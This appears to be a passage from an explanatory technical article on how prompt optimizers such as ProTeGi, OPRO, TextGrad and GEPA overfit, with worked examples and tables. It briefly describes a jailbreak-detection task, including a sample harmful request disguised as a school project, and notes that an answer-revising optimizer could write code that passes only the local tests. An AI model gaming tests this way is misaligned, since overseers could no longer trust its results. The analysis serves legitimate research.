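# Overfitting in prompt optimizers that learn from individual failures

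## What does it mean for a prompt optimizer to overfit?

A prompt is the text that a language model receives together with an input. It usually contains instructions that describe the task, what to watch for, and what form the answer should take. Small changes in wording can change how many answers are correct, and developers who use language models spend a lot of time rewriting prompts by trial and error. Prompt optimizers automate this by trying new instructions and keeping those that score better on examples with known answers, without changing the model itself. Several of the best-known optimizers, such as ProTeGi, TextGrad and GEPA, learn from individual failures by having a language model read the examples that went wrong and rewrite the instructions accordingly. OPRO and MIPROv2 rely more on scores and sampled examples.

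A prompt optimizer overfits when its edits raise the score more on the examples it worked with than on examples it never used. In mild cases, the new prompt is still better than the old one, but by less than the optimizer's log shows. In bad cases, it is no better at all. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) gives an example from a legal task, deciding whether a courtroom statement is hearsay. The optimizer's prompt raised accuracy from 68% to 80% on the 25 statements used to select it. On 49 other statements, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 69.4%. That is a difference of one statement, too few to call the new prompt worse, but the 12-point gain did not carry over.

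### One round of the loop

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran an optimizer simple enough to follow step by step. One of their tasks is TREC, in which a model sorts questions by the type of answer needed. There are 50 labels, such as HUM:ind for an individual person and NUM:date for a date. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, receives the list of labels, one question and a prompt. The starting prompt is just "Classify the question." With this prompt, the model labels about one question in ten correctly.

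The task model does the classifying, and the reflector is the language model that reads the results and writes the revised prompt. In most of these runs, the two are the same model.

In each round, the task model answers questions under the current prompt. The program picks four of the mistakes and gives the reflector the question, the wrong label and the right label for each, along with the current prompt and a short description of the task. It requests an instruction of under 120 words that will work on the task in general and not only on these four questions. The reflector writes four such instructions, called candidates. The program then scores the candidates and the current prompt on a separate batch of questions, 16 of them in the smallest version of the experiment. The best candidate replaces the current prompt only if it scores higher. This rule is called the acceptance gate. After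 20 rounds, the program returns the current prompt.

Other optimizers use different components in the same order. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) describes an eight-step optimizer that starts with a base prompt, collects failed examples, generates revised variants and chooses among them by validation accuracy. The eighth step, a final score on a test set, is outside the optimization loop. Optimization did not improve average test accuracy over six benchmarks, which was 74.5% with the plain prompts and between 74.0% and 74.3% with the optimized ones.

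### What the optimizer may read, and what it may only be scored on

The loop needs two sets of examples, and a fair evaluation needs a third. The reflector may read only the examples in the feedback set. Scores on the validation set determine which candidate survives. The test set is used only for the evaluation. In the main TREC runs, Hu and Tang gave the reflector mistakes from a pool of 256 questions, selected candidates on 16, 64 or 256 others, and kept 600 more for testing.

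Papers use different names for their sets of examples (training, mining, selection, development), but how the optimizer uses each set matters more than its name. Mitra and Mahmud's optimizer has a set called validation, but from the second round on the reflector reads every validation item whose outcome changed after the last edit, so the set also serves as a feedback set. In a small diagnostic, they tested how much reading the items affects the score. When 64 hearsay items were withheld from the optimizer, optimization raised the task model's correct answers on them from 44 to 47. When the optimizer received the same 64 items as feedback, the task model got 61 right. That is 95%, and such a score on a "test set" can mean only that the reflector has read it.

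Even if the reflector never reads the validation set, selection passes information about it into the surviving prompt. Each round of the TREC loop has five possible outcomes, because either one of the four candidates wins or none does. The choice can therefore carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information about the validation questions, and 20 rounds can carry at most about 46 bits. That is not much, but all of it favors prompts that happen to suit those 16 questions.

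The problem predates language models. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) addresses it for data analysis in general by letting the analyst consult the held-out data only through an algorithm that reveals very little about it. If a result on the training data roughly agrees with the held-out data, the analyst receives only a one-bit confirmation, not a score. Most self-improving systems have no such safeguard. Hu and Tang note that they reuse one evaluation set round after round.

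### Inflation, held-out gain and overstatement

The oldest measure of overfitting is the training-test gap, which is a prompt's score on the examples that shaped it minus its score on unseen ones. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies the same idea to error, so a prompt generalizes well if its error on the training examples is close to its error on the whole population. It also notes that training error may be a poor guide when there are few examples. According to *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026), a number of examples roughly proportional to L is enough to guarantee a small gap for every prompt of up to L tokens. Length matters because a vocabulary of v tokens allows v^L different prompts of length L, and the more prompts there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits the examples by chance. The guarantee covers even the worst prompt of that length,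 so an actual prompt may have a much smaller gap.

For optimizers that select on a validation set, the more useful comparison is between validation and test. Write V(p) for a prompt's validation score and U(p) for its score on unseen examples, with p₀ the starting prompt and p₁ the prompt that the optimizer returns. Then:

- inflation of p = V(p) − U(p)
- held-out gain = U(p₁) − U(p₀)
- overstatement = [V(p₁) − V(p₀)] − [U(p₁) − U(p₀)]

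Regrouping the terms of the last line shows that the overstatement equals the inflation of the returned prompt minus the inflation of the starting prompt. So the two measures agree only if the starting prompt scored the same on both sets, which it often did not.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports all four scores needed to see this. The agent searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations, and a reward between 0 and 1 measures the result. On 24 validation tasks, the starting prompt scored 0.672 and the returned prompt 0.874. On 500 test tasks, they scored 0.702 and 0.781. The returned prompt's inflation is 0.874 − 0.781 = 0.093. The gain was 0.202 on validation and 0.079 on test, so validation overstated the gain by 0.123. This overstatement is 0.030 larger than the inflation because the starting prompt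 happened to score 0.030 lower on the validation tasks than on the test tasks.

A lucky start has the opposite effect. Both cases occur in Hu and Tang's runs of GEPA with 16 validation items, on TREC and Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents. The table gives averages over five runs for these two tasks. The research agent's figures are in hundredths of the reward.

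| Task | Validation gain | Held-out gain | Overstatement | Inflation, returned prompt | Inflation, starting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | 20.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 9.3 | −3.0 |
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 14.1 | −5.5 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 17.6 | 24.6 | +7.0 |

Of the two classification tasks, Banking77 has much higher inflation, but TREC has slightly higher overstatement. The rankings differ because inflation is the amount to subtract from the returned prompt's score to predict its accuracy, while overstatement is the amount to subtract from the claimed improvement. The "generalization gap" that papers plot may be inflation. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), for example, plots the best validation accuracy minus test accuracy, with lower values counting as better.

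### Three sources of a gap

The most obvious source of overfitting is copied content. A reflector that reads four misclassified questions can write a rule about types of question, or it can copy the four questions and their labels into the prompt. A rule can also fall between the two. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two rules for a counting task, one to list every item before giving a total and one to count tomatoes as vegetables. The tomato rule is not a copied answer, but it helps only on inputs that include tomatoes. Copied answers and narrow rules like this one raise the score on the feedback set. They raise the validation score only if the validation examples resemble the feedback examples, or if the reflector has read the validation examples.

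Choosing among noisy scores can cause overfitting even without copying. Suppose that the four rewrites in a TREC round are equally good, and that each would label half of all questions correctly. On 16 questions, each should get 8 right, give or take 2. The best of the four will get about 10 right on average, or 63%, even though its true accuracy is 50%. (This calculation treats the rewrites' errors as independent. Real rewrites of one prompt share many mistakes, which shrinks the effect.) This upward bias in the winner's score is called the winner's curse. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible example on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one paragraph. GEPA fully scored nine candidates on 100 validation questions and returned one that scored 1.3 points higher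 than the starting prompt. On the test questions it scored 0.8 points lower than the starting prompt, a difference within the noise.

The test set may also differ from the tuning data in kind or difficulty. Fu and colleagues account for this by defining their gap as the error on a new distribution of inputs minus the error on the training data. They point out that a prompt can perform well on unseen examples from the original source and still fail on harder versions of the task or on related tasks.

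A prompt's validation score can exceed its test score even before the optimizer changes the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud tuned a prompt for competition mathematics on problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested it on problems from 2025. The starting prompt solved 62.5% of the validation problems and 53.3% of the test problems, an inflation of 9.2 points. The returned prompt solved 68.8% and 50.0%, an inflation of 18.8 points, about half of which was present at the start. The 2025 problems may have been harder, but with some 30 problems in each set, chance would explain the initial difference just as well. Subtracting the starting prompt's inflation corrects for a difference in difficulty if it affects both prompts equally, but not for any rewriting that tied the prompt to the older problems.

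### Why the size of the gap settles so little

All three sources produce the same kind of number, so you cannot tell from the number alone which source produced it. In the research agent's case, nearly half the words in the returned prompt are training questions with their answers, and more than half of the validation gain failed to appear on the test set. The evidence suggests that the copied answers did not cause this gap. Lumer and colleagues ran the agent on the 24 training questions, where copied answers should help most, and the returned prompt gained only 0.090. That is about what it gained on unrelated test tasks and far below its validation gain of 0.202. The training and validation tasks also had no topic in common, so the training answers should have been of little use in validation. They attribute the gap to selection on a small set with a noisy judge. This is the most likely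 explanation, but they did not test it directly by repeating the search with a larger validation set or repeated scoring to see whether the gap shrinks.

A small gap doesn't show that the optimized prompt is good either, since the surest way to get one is to leave the prompt unchanged. When Hu and Tang replaced their acceptance gate with a strict significance test on 16 Banking77 messages, the test accepted no rewrite in any of eight runs, so the average gap and the gain were both zero. In another of Giummarra and colleagues' HotpotQA runs, with a different task model, GEPA returned the starting prompt, so it avoided overfitting without improving the prompt.

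An average inflation near zero can also hide an overstated gain. In Hu and Tang's runs of MIPROv2 on TREC with 16 validation items, the returned prompts' validation scores exceeded their held-out scores by only 0.2 points on average, but the validation gain exceeded the held-out gain by 5.5 points. The starting prompt's inflation ranged from −30 to +7 points across the five validation sets. It was negative on average by chance, which offset the good luck of the selected prompts.

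The prompts with the smallest gaps are not necessarily the best ones either. Lumer and colleagues repeated their optimization with three random seeds and tested each result on the same 500 tasks. The overstatements were 0.034, 0.123 and 0.160, and the held-out gains were 0.112, 0.079 and 0.130, respectively, so the run with the largest overstatement also had the largest held-out gain.

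## How do ProTeGi, OPRO and TextGrad turn failures into new prompts?

ProTeGi, OPRO and TextGrad differ from the simple TREC loop, and from each other, in what the reflector reads and which examples are used to choose the prompts to keep. Those two choices largely determine how a prompt can overfit. The three papers date from 2023 and 2024 and report tests on models now several generations old, such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. The scores below therefore show how the methods performed when they were introduced, not what they can do with current models.

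### ProTeGi

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced ProTeGi in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. The name stands for Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients and comes from an analogy with neural networks. Neural network training computes a gradient, which shows how the error changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the error. A prompt has no weights, so ProTeGi uses a written criticism of the prompt, called the textual gradient, and edits the prompt to fix the problems it describes.

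Each round starts with a random minibatch of 64 training examples. The task model classifies them under the current prompt, and the program collects the mistakes in groups of four. For each group, the reflector receives the prompt and the four mistakes and generates four reasons why the prompt could have led to them. For each reason, it then uses the prompt, the mistakes and the reason to write an improved prompt, which it paraphrases twice. One group of four mistakes produces 4 edits and 8 paraphrases, or 12 candidates. To save model calls, the program keeps eight random candidates per parent prompt.

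The reflector is still given the mistakes when it edits the prompt, so details of an example can enter the prompt even if the criticism is general. In one of the paper's examples, the starting prompt asked whether a message was a jailbreak attack, an attempt to get past an AI system's protections. The task model missed a message that asked for common child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The criticism said only that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreak attacks, but the edited prompt asked whether a message was related to child grooming. That fits the missed message but no longer asks about jailbreak attacks.

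Edits can also go wrong without copying anything. In a task about false political statements, the starting prompt asked for "Yes" if the statement was a lie. One edit sensibly told the task model to consider the speaker's biases but also asked for "Yes" if the statement was true, which reversed the labels. ProTeGi depends on its selection step to remove candidates like these.

### Beam search and bandit selection

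A greedy search keeps only the best prompt after each round, so one bad choice can send the whole search in the wrong direction. A beam search keeps several prompts and develops all of them. ProTeGi keeps four prompts and runs for six rounds. From the second round on, it generates a total of up to 32 candidates from those four prompts and keeps the best four.

With the same number of model calls, beam search reached a test F1 of 0.85 on jailbreak detection, compared with 0.82 for a greedy search and 0.80 for a single large round. (Missed cases and false alarms both lower F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.) In ProTeGi's published pseudocode, each round selects only from the new prompts and has no acceptance gate, so four candidates move on even if all of them are worse than their parents.

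Testing 32 candidates on every training example would take a lot of compute, so ProTeGi treats selection as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and wants to find the best ones in as few pulls as possible. In ProTeGi, the machines are candidate prompts, and a pull is a test on a randomly chosen training example.

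Pryzant and colleagues compared several rules for choosing what to test next. One of them, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the prompt with the highest value of

Q + c √(log t / N)

where Q is the prompt's average score so far, N is the number of examples behind that average, t is the number of the current step, and c is a constant, set to 2 in these experiments. The second term is large for prompts with few tests. Suppose that after ten steps prompt A has 24 right answers out of 30 and prompt B has 14 out of 20. The formula gives 0.80 + 0.55 = 1.35 for A and 0.70 + 0.68 = 1.38 for B. B gets the next test despite its lower average, because the program knows less about it. When the budget runs out, the four prompts with the highest estimates survive.

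With a budget of 25 tests per candidate, UCB reached a test F1 of 0.83 on jailbreak detection, compared with 0.77 for dividing the tests equally. A rule that repeatedly tests all remaining candidates and drops the worst one has better theoretical guarantees for this problem, but it reached only 0.81.

Bandit selection tests candidates more efficiently, but it still tests them on examples from the same training set as the minibatches. The jailbreak dataset has 452 examples, and Pryzant and colleagues set aside 50 for development and 150 for testing. That leaves at most 252 for training, so a single minibatch covers about a quarter of them. Part of a candidate's score can therefore come from the same mistakes that the reflector read when writing it.

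In Pryzant and colleagues' experiments, test scores peaked after about three rounds on all four tasks. The researchers suggest that the prompts may have begun to overfit, or that the search may have got stuck at a prompt that further edits did not improve. The plot shows only test scores. Training scores would help distinguish these explanations, because overfitting would make training scores rise while test scores fell.

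The published test results are also somewhat optimistic, because each is the best test score among the four prompts in the final beam. A developer choosing among those prompts for real use would not have test labels. The starting prompt is a single prompt, so its score does not benefit from this selection.

### OPRO

OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), gives the reflector earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a new prompt that scores higher. It does not use criticisms.

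The search usually starts from an empty prompt or a plain one such as "Let's solve the problem." In each round, the reflector receives the 20 best instructions so far, in ascending order of training accuracy, with each accuracy rounded to a whole number. It also receives three random training examples with their correct answers, which show what the task looks like. It then writes eight new instructions, and the program scores them on the training examples and adds them to the history. The search runs for 200 rounds by default, so a full run can score up to 1,600 instructions.

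Yang and colleagues used small training sets. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, they used 3.5% of the training problems, or about 260. For each of the 23 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, they used 20% of the examples, or about 50.

A reflector can improve a prompt without knowing what went wrong because small changes in wording had large effects on these models. On the GSM8K test set, PaLM 2-L solved 71.8% of the problems with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." Combining the two as "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." lowered accuracy to 49.4%. Nobody could have predicted that from reading failed solutions, but a search over many wordings can find it by trial and error. In one run, training accuracy rose from 60.5% to 78.2% by the sixth round, with the instruction "Let's do the math!"

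Yang and colleagues also tried giving the reflector examples that earlier instructions had got wrong, instead of random ones, but the results were similar. They concluded that the errors alone did not provide enough information for the reflector to determine why the predictions were wrong. That conclusion applies to 2023 reflectors given errors without written analysis.

OPRO does less than ProTeGi to encourage its reflector to copy examples, because it shows only three at a time and does not instruct the reflector to fix them. An instruction like "Let's do the math!" is also too short to contain copied answers. Copying is still possible because the examples recur. On a BIG-Bench Hard task, with three examples per round from a pool of about 50, each example appears about 12 times over 200 rounds, and the same examples are used to score the prompts.

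Some of the longer instructions contain specific cases. One task asks for the funniest edit of an artist's or film's name, and an instruction from round 38 includes "The Police" changed to "The Polite", along with two similar edits. The reflector may have taken these from the training examples or made them up. The instruction scored 82% in training, and one from round 18 without specific names scored 80%, a difference of one answer among the 50 training examples.

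The reflector can also imitate instructions that scored well by luck, since an instruction that happens to suit the training examples stays near the top of the list. Scoring it again would not reveal the problem, because the training examples stay the same throughout the search and the task model runs at temperature 0. At that setting, it chooses the most likely next word each time, so its answers are nearly the same on every run.

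By default, OPRO uses the training examples for both feedback and selection, with no separate validation set, and the user can take the instruction with the highest training accuracy. Yang and colleagues defend this with a test in two settings, where they divided the examples into equal thirds for training, validation and testing and found that validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy. They argue that overfitting does less harm when it affects all candidates about equally, because the instruction that ranks first in training will then also rank first on new examples.

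That is a reasonable argument for continuing the search, but a weaker one for trusting its final choice. The curves, averaged over three repetitions, show that later instructions tend to be better than early ones. They don't show that the instruction with the highest training score is the best of many late instructions with nearly equal scores. Even if the ranking is right, the winner's training score will be too high. In Yang and colleagues' results, training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy. Their main GSM8K table also lists the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models, so, as with ProTeGi, test results helped determine which prompt they reported.

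### TextGrad

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) returned to written criticism and applied it to systems with more than one model call. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) places TextGrad among the first methods to extend prompt optimization from single models to such systems. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*.

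When a system has several steps, a bad result does not show which step needs to change. In neural networks, backpropagation solves this problem by working backwards from the final error, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed. TextGrad does something similar with text. It treats the system as a graph in which every prompt, question, intermediate result and answer is a node, with a link to whatever a model or tool produced from it.

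In the simplest case, a prompt and a question produce an answer, and the answer receives an evaluation. TextGrad then works backwards:

1. The reflector reads the answer and its evaluation and writes how the answer should improve.
2. It reads the prompt, the question, the answer and that criticism, and writes how the prompt should improve.
3. It reads the prompt and the criticism of the prompt, and writes a new prompt.

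If several later steps use the same text, TextGrad collects the criticism from all of them. Generating this criticism takes at most one model call per link in the graph each round.

In one of the paper's examples, the task model has to count the vegetables in a list. It counts three yams as one, so it answers seven instead of nine. The criticism recommends that the prompt tell the model to state each quantity and the sum, which would help with any list. The reflector's standing instructions encourage such general advice, because it should assume that the prompt will be used in similar ways in the future and give no feedback on what already works.

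The reflector does not always follow these instructions. In another example, the task model correctly counts eight animals, and the reflector recommends a shorter answer so that the function that checks it will run faster. TextGrad's developers anticipated some of this and warn in the instructions for the rewriting step that feedback may be noisy. They wrote all these instructions by hand. A later project, *metaTextGrad*, is meant to optimize the optimizers.

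To optimize a prompt, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TextGrad for 12 rounds with a minibatch of three training examples in each, or 36 examples, some possibly repeated. TextGrad joins the criticisms from the three examples into one text. The reflector also receives the full questions and answers when it rewrites the prompt, so it could copy them. An optional setting called momentum adds earlier versions of the prompt to the reflector's input.

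After each round, the program scores the new prompt on a validation set and keeps it only if it does better than the previous one. The validation set had 100 examples each for object counting and word sorting, and 300 for GSM8K. On object counting, the reflector learned from 36 rollouts, while the validation checks used about 1,200.

This gate allows less overfitting than OPRO's selection. The reflector never reads the validation examples, and each round has only two possible outcomes, so twelve rounds can reveal at most 12 bits of information about those examples, compared with up to 46 in the TREC loop.

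However, the basic update does not include the gate. The short program that the TextGrad paper offers as a simple implementation replaces the prompt after every minibatch without validation. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, call this naive selection, in contrast to validated selection, and their experiments also cast doubt on the comparison with gradients. A developer who copies the short program ends up with whatever prompt the last minibatch of three examples produced. When a paper compares its own method with "TextGrad", the result can therefore depend on which version its authors ran.

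With validation, the original test results were good for their time. With GPT-4o as the reflector and GPT-3.5 as the task model, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on object counting, from 76.7% to 79.8% on word sorting, and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K. The optimized counting prompt contains instructions to list each item with its quantity and check the total, but no training questions.

### Improving a prompt or improving one answer

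TextGrad can also revise a single answer, such as a solution to one science question, a program for one coding problem or the structure of one molecule. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this instance optimization. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o revised each solution three times, and a majority vote over all the versions decided the final answer. Accuracy rose from 51% to 55%.

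A prompt has to work on questions that the reflector has never seen, but a revised answer only has to be right for its own question. Details that would count as overfitting in a prompt therefore help the answer. Because TextGrad's GPQA and coding results come from revising answers, only its results on object counting, word sorting and GSM8K are evidence about whether its prompts generalize.

An answer can still overfit to the way it is checked. In the coding experiments, the reflector saw the results of a few local tests, but the final score depended on further tests on the LeetCode website. A program could pass the local tests by handling only those cases. The instructions to the evaluating model therefore warned that harder tests would follow and that passing the local ones was not enough.

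For reusable prompts, the original setups compare as follows:

| Method | What the reflector reads | What candidates are scored on | Where overfitting can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProTeGi | The current prompt, four mistakes at a time, and its own criticisms of the prompt | Random training examples, which can include the mistakes it has read | Edits that fit a few mistakes; selection on the same data; no acceptance gate in the pseudocode |
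| OPRO | The 20 best earlier prompts with their scores, and three random training examples with answers | The same training examples in every round (about 260 for GSM8K, about 50 per BIG-Bench Hard task) | Up to 1,600 candidates scored on one small set; new prompts that imitate lucky ones; details copied from examples |
| TextGrad | Full questions and answers for three training examples, with criticisms | A separate validation set of 100 or 300 examples; none in the short program | Edits that fit the latest three examples; repeated use of one validation set; no check at all without the gate |

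## How do GEPA and the other DSPy optimizers write and select prompts?

GEPA and MIPROv2 are available in DSPy, an open-source framework that treats a system of language model calls as a program and tunes its prompts automatically. The developer supplies the program, some examples and a function, called a metric, that scores the program's output. The optimizer returns a copy of the program with new prompts.

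DSPy's tutorial *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* uses a program that writes haiku about a given place, season and mood. The metric checks the number of lines and syllables, the use of first-person pronouns and several other features. The starting prompt for the writing step was "Write a classical haiku given the provided inputs." GEPA replaced it with a long list of requirements, and the score rose from 78.1% to 90.1%. The tutorial gives only one score for each version, so it does not show how much of the gain would carry over to new inputs.

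### Demonstrations from successful runs

The simplest DSPy optimizers don't change the instructions. They add demonstrations, which are worked examples inside the prompt. The training data for a program with several steps rarely include good examples for every step. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) tests a HotpotQA program in which one step writes search queries and another writes the answer. The data contain correct answers but no examples of good search queries.

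Bootstrapping creates possible demonstrations for each step of a program. It runs the program on training questions, keeps the runs that score well, and uses each step's input and output in those runs as a possible demonstration for that step. A version with random search builds 16 sets of demonstrations by default, scores each on a validation set and returns the best.

Some DSPy optimizers deliberately copy training examples into the prompt as demonstrations. DSPy's *Optimizers* guide warns that demonstrations tend to overfit because they describe the particular examples they came from, while instructions tend to transfer better. This is only a rule of thumb, and demonstrations scored higher than instructions in the HotpotQA experiment. The small model Llama-3-8B scored 36.1% on the test set without optimization, 39.3% with the best optimized instructions and 45.8% with demonstrations from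 random search. A copied example can help with new questions if it shows the model how to approach them.

### MIPROv2

MIPROv2 tunes instructions and demonstrations together. It is the current version of MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced, and it works in three stages:

1. It bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for each step of the program.
2. A language model writes several instructions for each step. It reads a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code, some of the bootstrapped demonstrations and a random tip such as "be creative" or "be concise".
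3. The optimizer searches for the best combination of these instructions and demonstrations.

In the experiments that compared MIPROv2 with GEPA, MIPROv2's third stage chose from 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations for each step. A program with two steps therefore has 18⁴, or 104,976, possible combinations. MIPROv2 can try only a small fraction of them, so it uses Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the scores so far and uses it to choose what to try next. Its method, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, separates earlier trials into better and worse ones and favors choices that are more common among the better ones.

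According to DSPy's reference for MIPROv2, each trial runs one combination on 35 validation examples by default. Every five trials, also by default, MIPROv2 schedules the combination with the best average so far for a test on the full validation set. It returns the combination with the highest score on that full set.

MIPROv2 writes all its instructions before the first trial, and the search only chooses among them. As Opsahl-Ong and colleagues point out, this means that results from earlier trials cannot improve the proposals. A failure on a validation example therefore cannot lead to a new sentence about that example. MIPROv2 can still overfit by selecting a combination of instructions and demonstrations that scores well by chance, or by using demonstrations that suit only a few kinds of input.

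A fixed pool also limits what the optimizer can learn. One version of HotpotQA required different answer formats for people, dates, places and other kinds of answers. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had to state these rules in the starting prompt because their optimizers could not yet infer all of them from the data.

### SIMBA and other optimizers that read examples

SIMBA, another DSPy optimizer, learns by comparing good and bad attempts at the same example. In each round, it takes 32 training examples and makes six attempts at each, using programs that have scored well so far. It then ranks the examples by the difference between their best and worst scores. For each example at the top of the list, it edits a program by adding either a successful attempt as a demonstration or a rule that a language model writes based on the attempts.

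An example that fails in all six attempts has no difference between its best and worst scores, so it goes to the bottom of the list. SIMBA creates at most seven new programs per round and will usually reach that limit before it gets to such an example. It therefore learns mostly from tasks the model can already do some of the time.

SIMBA has no separate validation set, according to the source code in its DSPy reference. It scores the new programs on the same 32 examples it used to write them. After eight rounds, it scores up to seven programs, including the original, on the full training set and returns the best. Like OPRO, it selects prompts by scoring them on examples whose contents may have shaped them.

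Two other specialized optimizers also use examples. AvatarOptimizer, which is for agents that use tools, shows a language model examples with high and low scores and asks it to explain the difference and suggest edits. InferRules extracts general rules from successful demonstrations, so it does not learn from failures.

### GEPA step by step

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, learns from written feedback, as ProTeGi and TextGrad do, but keeps a growing pool of candidate prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced it in *GEPA* in July 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026. On six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average test score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 reached 58.7 with a similar number of rollouts.

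The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the examples into a feedback set and a validation set, which the paper calls the Pareto set. For HotpotQA, these had 150 and 300 examples.
2. Put the starting program in the pool and score it on every validation example.
3. Choose a parent from the pool, using the validation scores as described below.
4. Choose one step of the program to revise, taking the steps in turn.
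5. Run the parent on a minibatch of three feedback examples, and record its reasoning, outputs, scores and any comments from the evaluator.
6. Give these records and the step's current prompt to the reflector, which writes a new prompt.
7. Run the revised program on the same three examples. Discard it unless its total score is higher than the parent's.
8. If the revised program passes, add it to the pool and score it on every validation example.
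9. Repeat steps 3 to 8 until the rollouts run out, then return the candidate with the highest average validation score.

The acceptance gate in step 7 protects less against overfitting than TextGrad's, which uses separate validation examples. GEPA tests the new prompt on the same three examples the reflector was just shown, so a prompt can pass by chance or because it contains one of their answers.

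This gate compares only total scores, so a revision passes if it fixes two examples and breaks one, but not if it fixes one and breaks one. GEPA's *Acceptance Criterion* describes looser alternatives, such as accepting ties or accepting any revision that improves at least one example.

The gate mainly saves compute. In the HotpotQA experiment, testing a revision on the minibatch took 3 rollouts, compared with 300 for the full validation set. A revision that passes the gate stays in the pool even if its average validation score is lower than its parent's.

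The documentation is inconsistent about whether the reflector also reads successful examples. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* describes a process that drops examples with perfect scores from the minibatch, so the reflector reads only failures. According to GEPA's *optimize*, the reference for the underlying library, GEPA skips the update only when every example in the minibatch has a perfect score. The second description fits the published method better, since the reflection prompt also includes a request for strategies that worked.

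### How GEPA chooses a parent

GEPA chooses which candidate to revise using scores on individual validation examples. For each example, it finds the highest score so far and every candidate that reached it. From these candidates, it removes any that are dominated, meaning that another candidate scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier. GEPA picks one of them at random, with a probability proportional to the number of examples on which it has the highest score. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, this rule did better than always revising the candidate with the best average, which can leave the search stuck on one approach.

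Suppose that the pool contains three prompts, and that the validation set has five examples scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Prompt | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 | Average | Credits | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 4 | 4/6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | removed | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 2/6 |

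Prompt A does at least as well as B on every example and better on example 3, so GEPA removes B and never revises it. A gets credits for examples 1, 2 and 3, and C gets one for example 4. Both also get a credit for example 5, where every prompt scored zero and so tied for the highest score. C therefore has two of the six credits, and GEPA revises it a third of the time, although its average score is the lowest of the three. If the search ended here, GEPA would return A.

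This makes sense if C contains useful information that A lacks, because a revision of C might keep that information and also handle the other examples. But C may have solved example 4 by luck. GEPA normally scores each candidate only once per validation example, and the task models in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments ran at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, so their answers could vary from run to run. A lucky answer would keep C on the frontier at least until another candidate solved example 4.

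### What the reflector writes

GEPA's reflection prompt tells the reflector to look through the responses and feedback for "niche and domain specific factual information" and to put everything it finds into the new prompt. The stated reason is that the task model may not have access to this information later. The reflection prompt also asks for any generalizable strategy the task model used. TextGrad's instructions, in contrast, encourage general advice.

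Specific information from one example is useful when it also applies to others. In the haiku task, the metric runs the same checks on every poem, so a comment about first-person pronouns in one poem supports a rule that helps with all of them. The prompt GEPA wrote forbids these pronouns.

Rules from question-answering tasks can combine general advice with narrow examples. One of Agrawal and colleagues' HotpotQA prompts instructs the task model to search for a region when the question asks for the region's population and the first search has found only a small parish within it. The prompt gives "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" as an example query. The rule could help with many questions, but the example, which probably came from a training question, would directly answer very few.

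The evaluator's comments also affect how much the reflector can copy. In the HotpotQA experiments, the comments listed the relevant documents the program had not yet found. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) used GEPA on the task of deciding whether a medical note contains an error. For notes with errors, the comments included the wrong sentence and its correction.

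One of their training notes describes a person with unusually high activity of the enzyme phosphoribosyl pyrophosphate synthetase and wrongly gives the diagnosis as homocystinuria instead of gout. A reflector could write that high activity of this enzyme points to gout, which would help with other notes about the disease. It could instead write that a note with this opening sentence contains an error, which would help only with this note. Either edit could fix the mistake, and the gate would accept both.

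GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that it is normal for early prompts to contain content from training examples, and that GEPA gradually turns specific patterns into general rules. The reflector may do this in later rounds, but the algorithm does not require it. The default gate considers only scores, so keeping an old example carries no penalty unless it lowers the score.

The same page advises developers to include as much detail in the feedback as possible, including reference solutions. That gives the reflector more to learn from but also more answers to copy into the prompt. To prevent this, developers can replace the default reflection step with one that forbids copying specific values from the feedback.

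### How validation scores influence the search

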